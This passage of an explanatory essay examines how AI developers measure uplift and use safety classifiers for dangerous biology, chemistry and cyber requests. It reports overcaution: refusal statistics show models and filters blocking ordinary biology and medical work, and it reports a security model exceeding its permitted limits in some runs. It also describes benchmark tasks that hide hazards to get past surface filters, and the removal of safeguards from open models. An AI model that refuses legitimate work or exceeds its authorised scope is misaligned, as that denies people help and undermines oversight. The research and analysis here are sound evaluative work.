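Making a new kind of weapon also requires solving a research problem, which either person manages 10% of the time. The expert's overall chance is then 9% and the novice's is 0.5%. A different model might raise the chance of solving the research problem to 50% without teaching any laboratory skills. The expert's chance would rise to 45%, but the novice's would rise only to 2.5%, because the novice still usually fails at the routine work. A trial that recruited only novices would make this model look nearly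 harmless.

OpenAI's biological thresholds roughly follow this division. High covers novices and known threats, and Critical mainly covers experts and new threats. These thresholds leave out a model that helps experts make known weapons faster or more reliably. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI rated such help Medium, which still allowed it to release the model. It reasoned that the risk was limited because experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". Expertise does limit how much a model can add, but the risk of losing their reputation won't deter experts who don't care about keeping it.

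The 2025 framework has no Medium level. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers. The lowest includes models that lower barriers for experts, while the middle tier for cyberattacks concerns "small organizations", which may have skilled staff but too few of them. These choices are defensible, but they mean the same amount of help can count for more or less depending on who receives it.

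Money and equipment matter as well as expertise. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both can be true because a model can help a capable group considerably without enabling it to make something new. The finding weakens the common assumption that well-resourced groups gain little from a model because they could succeed without it. These groups can already pay for specialists and laboratories, so help that is significant for them goes beyond what a search engine or a textbook provides.

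A group's resources also affect which baseline is realistic for it. A well-funded team can rent powerful computers, run a downloadable model and remove its safeguards, while a novice may only know how to open a popular chatbot. Refusals by that chatbot might therefore stop many novices but few well-funded teams, and a developer worried about novices needs those refusals to be reliable. A well-funded team may also be able to steal a closed model's weights. Refusals offer no protection against that, so a developer worried about such a team needs strong security.

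### What agreement would require

Companies could remove much of the confusion by stating their comparisons in full. A useful statement would give the year and list the tools. It would say whether those tools include AI models and, if so, whose models they are and whether their safeguards are working. It would also describe the users and report results separately for novices, experts and well-resourced groups, because an average could hide a large gain for one of them. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least say whether their baseline includes modern AI.

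Developers would also need to report two figures, one measured against a fixed year and one against what attackers can get today. Suppose companies agreed to strengthen safeguards once a model was 50% more capable than the starting point, however little it added to the previous release. In the series of ten releases, the fourth model would be 46% above the starting point and the fifth 61%. The fifth developer would have to act even though its own model added only 10%.

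That developer would have good reason to complain that four others had used up the allowance. An agreement would have to settle whether the earlier developers must strengthen their safeguards too. Those with closed models could do this, but nobody could add safeguards to copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

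## Why classifiers built on exposure misjudge requests for capability

A developer that has chosen a baseline and decided whose uplift counts still has to apply its rules to millions of messages. People can't read them all in time, so safety classifiers make most of the decisions. Developers usually build these classifiers with methods from content moderation, which work much better for slurs than for requests for dangerous help.

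### From a policy to a score

The developer trains a model on texts that annotators have labelled allowed or forbidden under a written policy. For each new text, the model estimates the probability that an annotator would label it forbidden. The developer picks a cut-off, such as 0.5, and the system blocks any text whose estimate is above it.

The classifier's score estimates the chance that an annotator would forbid a text, which doesn't measure how likely somebody is to get hurt. A crude insult and a working set of weapon instructions can both score 0.95, because an annotator would almost certainly forbid both.

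Lowering the cut-off blocks more dangerous texts but also more harmless ones, and it doesn't correct a model that ranks texts in the wrong order. Suppose a nurse's question about vaccines scores 0.4 and a disguised request for help with a pathogen scores 0.3. Any cut-off low enough to block the disguised request also blocks the nurse's question.

The labels also depend on which test the policy applies. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models ordinary tasks, such as translation, involving harmful text. They counted a faithful translation as a harmful response, reasoning that a professional translator would refuse the work. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec treated such translation as acceptable because the user already has the text. Classifiers trained on these two rules would label the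 same translation differently, even if both worked correctly.

The two annotators in that study agreed closely on which responses were harmful, scoring 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The standard tools matched the annotators' labels less well: Perspective and the first Llama Guard were less than 73% accurate, and the next two versions of Llama Guard were about 80% accurate. Part of the shortfall probably comes from a mismatch between the tools' policies and OpenAI's rules, which Chu and colleagues used to decide what was harmful.

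### Why the usual cues fail

Hostile wording is a good cue for hate speech, where the wording does much of the harm, but a poor one for requests for help making weapons, because someone who wants to fix a failing step in the process has every reason to sound like a student. A classifier trained mainly on abusive text will therefore tend to allow polite technical requests for such help. It may also block a thriller scene in which a poisoner threatens his victims, even if it contains no usable method.

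Training a classifier on dangerous subjects can also lead it to flag harmless requests, because attackers share most of their vocabulary with scientists and engineers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a user who asked for code using "unsafe", a standard feature of the programming language Rust. Some models treated the request as a security risk.

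*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes two tasks that show how misleading vocabulary can be in biology. One is a request for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The other is a request for help producing a protein whose sequence is in an attached file. That protein is a toxin, but the request doesn't use the word.

Annotators without specialist training also introduce errors. They can recognise quantities, temperatures and numbered steps, but they usually can't tell whether the steps would work. A useless recipe and a correct one then get the same label, so the classifier learns to recognise what instructions look like but not whether they help.

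Labelling prompts is difficult even when it requires no knowledge of chemistry. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 hard prompts from an existing safety dataset, chosen because an earlier classifier had put their probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The new labels matched the old ones only 72% of the time. Where several people labelled the same prompt, their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They judged only what the user wanted and whether it was harmful, which is easier than judging whether an answer would work.

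Hiring specialists helps. Wintermute and colleagues had 14 specialists write their tasks, but they needed only 107 tasks, and a classifier may need far more examples. At five minutes each, labeling 100,000 examples would take specialists more than 8,000 hours.

Even a specialist can't label what isn't in the text, such as the user's skill or what the user could have found without the model. Several answers that each look harmless can also cause harm together.

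### What the measured errors look like

Researchers have measured both kinds of error most thoroughly in biology. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. They gave each combination 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, which often contained alarming words, and 46 fictional tasks that avoided such words but concealed a hazard, usually in attached data. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

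The researchers conclude that refusals mostly followed the "surface text" of a request. They point out that the combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more concealed hazards, with a correlation of 0.91. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cautious company's product might refuse more of both even if it examined each request carefully. Better evidence is that most refusals came from the provider's filter, which can block a request before the model has opened any files. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%.

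Many of the study's researchers work at biotechnology firms, which benefit from fewer refusals. The researchers don't claim that a model should accept every routine task. They wrote the hazardous tasks to get past a superficial check, so the results show that a filter can miss a well-hidden hazard, but they don't show how often real attackers hide one.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks. Each task had three versions that were essentially the same except for the target protein. The benign version used a human protein, the borderline version used one from a serious pathogen, and the dual-use version used a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. On average, the models refused 20.0% of the benign versions, 33.6% of the borderline versions and 41.8% of the dual-use versions.

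Refusal rates varied widely around those averages. Llama 3.3 70B refused almost nothing, while Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of even the benign prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the benign prompts and all of the dual-use ones. Its successor, Opus 4.7, also refused all of the dual-use prompts, but it refused 76.6% of the benign ones. On this test, the stricter behaviour denied biologists much more legitimate help without blocking any more dual-use requests. Grok 4.20 had the widest gap between the two rates, refusing 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and only 3.0% of the benign ones.

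*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 prompts that a model should refuse if they come from the general public and 144 that it should answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the risky prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. But Sonnet 4.6 also refused almost a quarter of the prompts it should have answered, while most models refused fewer than 2% of them. The strictest models' mistakes clustered in themes near the boundary, where the prompts ask for basic or commonly known information about risky subjects. A student's question about the history of biological weapons would probably fall there.

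| Study | Prompts to answer, share refused | Risky prompts, share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Wintermute and colleagues | 7–74% | 1–62% |
| Weidener and colleagues | 0–92% | 0–100% |
| Marshall and colleagues | 0–24% | 6–96% |

The ranges run from the most permissive model to the strictest. The columns don't measure quite the same thing, because each team decided for itself what counted as risky.

Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered every prompt in one dangerous theme, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety. Even for the four models that refused risky prompts most often, this theme accounted for over 40% of each model's mistaken answers.

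However, a system can become safer without raising more false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of risky prompts in May 2026 and 73.5% in July, while its answers to harmless prompts hardly changed. By July, nearly all of its refusals came from a filter outside the model. Such filters can therefore be more selective than the one that blocked 40% of the routine tasks for GPT-5.5.

Independent figures for chemistry and security seem to be scarcer. Weidener and colleagues cite a study by Noever and McKee in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances and a Mistral model tried to answer all of them, but both models are now old. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders have encountered high refusal rates across the leading models. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many of the refusals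 were mistakes.

### Ten million requests

When malicious requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier can flag far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier detects 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the others. It flags 95 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 527 is correct.

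A developer that banned everyone the classifier flagged would ban hundreds of innocent people for each malicious one. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000.

Whether the mistakes are acceptable depends on what the 95 people would have done. If each wrong refusal wastes six minutes of somebody's time, 50,000 of them waste 5,000 hours. That is a small loss if even one of the 95 would have used the answer to kill thousands of people, but far too large if they would only have stolen bicycles.

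A low overall false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million requests concern biology, and all the false alarms fall on them. The classifier then blocks half the biology requests, although its overall false-alarm rate is still 0.5%. If the company published only the overall rate, its filter would look nearly perfect even though biologists would find the product almost unusable.

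Something like this may have happened with Claude Fable 5. According to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Anthropic describes the model's biology and chemistry classifier as targeting dual-use content that could give malicious actors uplift, and reports an average rate below 5% of sessions. But Fable 5 refused standard medical-exam questions on subjects such as anatomy, and ordinary cases of inherited metabolic disease, at rates well above that average.

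The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's average presumably includes many sessions unrelated to biology. The researchers also couldn't determine whether the documented classifier caused the refusals. An anatomy question that medical students answer every year seems unlikely to give an attacker any uplift. If the classifier was responsible, it was reacting to the subject of the questions rather than to any uplift the answers would provide.

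### Checking twice

Running two checks in sequence can reduce false alarms. A fast classifier picks out every message on a sensitive subject, and a slower reasoning model examines only those messages. Suppose the fast classifier passes on the 100,000 biology requests, including all 100 malicious ones, and the second check has the same error rates as before. The second check flags 95 malicious requests and about 500 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in six is correct, compared with one in 527.

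This improvement assumes that the second check can achieve a false-alarm rate of 0.5% among biology questions. That is much harder than achieving it among all requests, most of which look nothing like an attack. The first classifier has already removed the easy cases, so the second check has to distinguish between people asking about the same subject in the same vocabulary.

The evidence that reasoning helps is still thin. Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge whether each task was acceptable, as well as to perform it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards when judging the tasks, up from 13% when performing them. But the filters blocked so many requests that only a small sample were left for the models to decide. Asking a model to look for danger may also make it warier of legitimate work. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself, not the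 filters, refused 20% of the routine tasks when judging them, against about 4% when asked to perform them.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers instead rely on a written set of rules for what to allow and block. Clear rules can make the boundary more precise, but the classifier may still not follow it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* includes a case in which such a classifier blocked an educational biology question that posed no weapons risk. The researchers had searched for cases where models disagreed, so the example doesn't show how common the mistake is.

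Ferrao and colleagues trained classifiers to write down what the user is trying to achieve before deciding whether the request is harmful. Their best version had a higher average score across five safety benchmarks than any other system they tested. Training on intent corrected some errors in both directions, including missed attacks that were hidden in cover stories and wrongly flagged requests that were harmless but contained alarming words.

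This helps a novelist whose purpose is obvious, but, as with the platforms' rules on intent, a user's purpose doesn't determine how much an answer would help. A competent attacker will also write a prompt that leads even a careful reader to infer a legitimate purpose.

### Judging the answer

A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by judging what the model is about to write. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it described in 2025, rewards a model for giving the most helpful answer its safety rules allow, rather than teaching it to decide from the request alone whether to refuse. If a user asks how a historical poisoning worked, the model can explain who did it, how investigators traced it and why the poison was hard to detect, while leaving out how to make the poison.

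This suits requests for capability, because a polite tone doesn't affect whether the answer contains a working method. OpenAI, assessing its own product, claims that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, although improving one often worsens the other.

In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a written rubric to judge answers that three commercial models gave to real users' questions. An answer fails their dual-use criterion if it contains working code for an attack, step-by-step instructions for an illegal act, specific doses for self-harm or ready-made disinformation. They found that 4.59% of the answers failed.

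Another language model graded the answers. On 222 answers that people had also graded, 87% of the failures it reported were genuine, and it found 75% of the genuine failures. If those figures held for the dual-use criterion, the true failure rate would be about 5.3% (4.59% × 0.87 ÷ 0.75). But the figures cover all the safety and fairness criteria that the model graded, so its accuracy on dual-use answers could be better or worse. The questions came from ordinary users, so the result doesn't show how the tested models would respond to determined attackers.

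Operational detail is a much better sign of uplift than hostile language, since vague answers rarely help anyone do anything difficult. But a long set of instructions copied from a manual available in any library may add very little. A very short answer can also matter a great deal. If someone who has been stuck for weeks asks whether the fault lies in the third step of a procedure, the reply "yes" might be the only help they needed, yet it would pass a rubric that looks for operational detail because it contains no instructions.

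### Checking the user

Some people have a legitimate need for the same help that a classifier ought to block. A security engineer who has a bank's permission to test its defences needs the same working attack as a thief, and an equally skilled thief would gain as much from it. Even a perfectly accurate measure of uplift can't distinguish them. The relevant difference is the bank's permission, which the developer can confirm only by checking who the user is.

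OpenAI began verifying users for security work in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that individuals can verify their identity online and companies can apply for a whole team. By April, OpenAI was extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and a smaller vetted group could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses legitimate security work less often. OpenAI may limit access for customers who don't want it to keep their data, because it then can't see what they are doing.

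In August, OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme for defenders into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, although the model still refuses some requests, such as attacks on live systems. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer such requests. According to The Next Web, OpenAI recommends Blue for uses such as malware analysis and incident response, and Red for uses such as authorised security testing.

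GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, followed on 5 November 2026. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and released it first to selected Daybreak Red customers. By default, programmatic requests must come from networks OpenAI has approved. OpenAI also checks whether the model's actions match what the customer is authorized to do, which is close to asking whether the bank agreed.

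Anthropic has made a similar division. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one model, and the company's Glasswing programme gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block. For biology, Marshall and colleagues propose letting verified researchers ask about dual-use methods while keeping the most dangerous subjects closed to nearly everyone.

Verified access reduces false alarms without making the classifier more accurate. If security professionals send 20,000 of the 50,000 harmless requests that the classifier blocks, moving those professionals to an unfiltered model removes 40% of the false alarms. The public classifier can then stay strict, because the people it would have hindered most have another way to get an answer. But the developer takes the risk that someone will lie during the checks, steal an approved account or misuse access that they obtained honestly.

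The published results mostly measure how willing these models are to help. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests in OpenAI's internal test. Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* (2026) reports 96% for GPT-6 Cyber on building attacks on known flaws and 97% on authorised tests of live defences. Whether these figures are excellent or alarming depends on whether every customer is honest. To interpret them, an outsider would need to know how often the models also help someone who has no authority to attack the target.

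OpenAI reports that, without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its permitted limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That is a large improvement, but the figures don't cover cases where a customer lied about the task.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is stronger the closer downloadable models come to OpenAI's at the task in question.

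### Uplift, or a finer list of topics?

None of these designs estimates uplift, the difference between what a user could do with the answer and without it. Two-stage checks sort requests by topic and then examine them more closely, rubrics are used to check for detail, and verified access depends on identity and permission. Each is still a better guide to danger than hostile wording.

The benchmarks don't reveal the difference either, because they also define danger mainly by topic. Weidener and colleagues labeled a prompt dual-use if its target was a toxin or came from a controlled organism. Some of their tasks ask for a molecule that binds tightly to the target, and one that binds to a toxin might be the start of a treatment. A filter that only checked each name against a list of controlled organisms and toxins could score almost perfectly.

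The kind of task also affected whether Anthropic's models refused. With harmless human proteins, they refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. This is closer to judging by uplift, since a new design usually adds more than an analysis of something that already exists. But 99.8% of the refusals gave the same type of reason, which the researchers think is more consistent with a few fixed templates than with case-by-case reasoning. The models may have been following a list that included kinds of task as well as topics.

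Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't measure uplift. Their graders checked whether an answer contained the substance the user had asked for, whether or not it was accurate, complete or usable. A false answer to a dangerous question would therefore get the same mark as a correct one.

A better test would reverse Weidener and colleagues' approach by keeping the topic and wording the same and changing only how much the answer helps. Researchers could use a harmless task that is hard for beginners, such as repairing an unusual old radio. They would write a policy that forbids help with the repair and train a classifier on it in the usual way. Then they would write pairs of equally detailed answers. In some pairs, one answer would identify the real fault and the other a plausible but wrong one. In other pairs, both answers would be correct, but a beginner could find one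 online within a minute and could hardly find the other.

Small trials would establish which answer in each pair added more to what beginners could do with the internet alone. The researchers would then check whether the classifier scored that answer higher. A classifier responding only to topic and detail would be right in about half the pairs. With 100 pairs, such a classifier would get 60 or more right less than 3% of the time, so getting well over 60 right would be good evidence that the classifier was detecting something about uplift.

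Most current classifiers would probably fail, particularly on the pairs that differ in availability, because a classifier that receives only the text cannot look up what else is online. A reasoning model with a search engine might do better, but it would cost more to run and would still have to guess how skilled the user is.

A classifier that failed could still be useful for recognising the kinds of help that specialists had already listed as dangerous, but it would depend on that list being right. If the list omits a dangerous subject, the classifier may miss every request about it. The theme that most of the 52 models answered in full may be one such omission. The developer would also have to retrain the classifier each time specialists revised the list.
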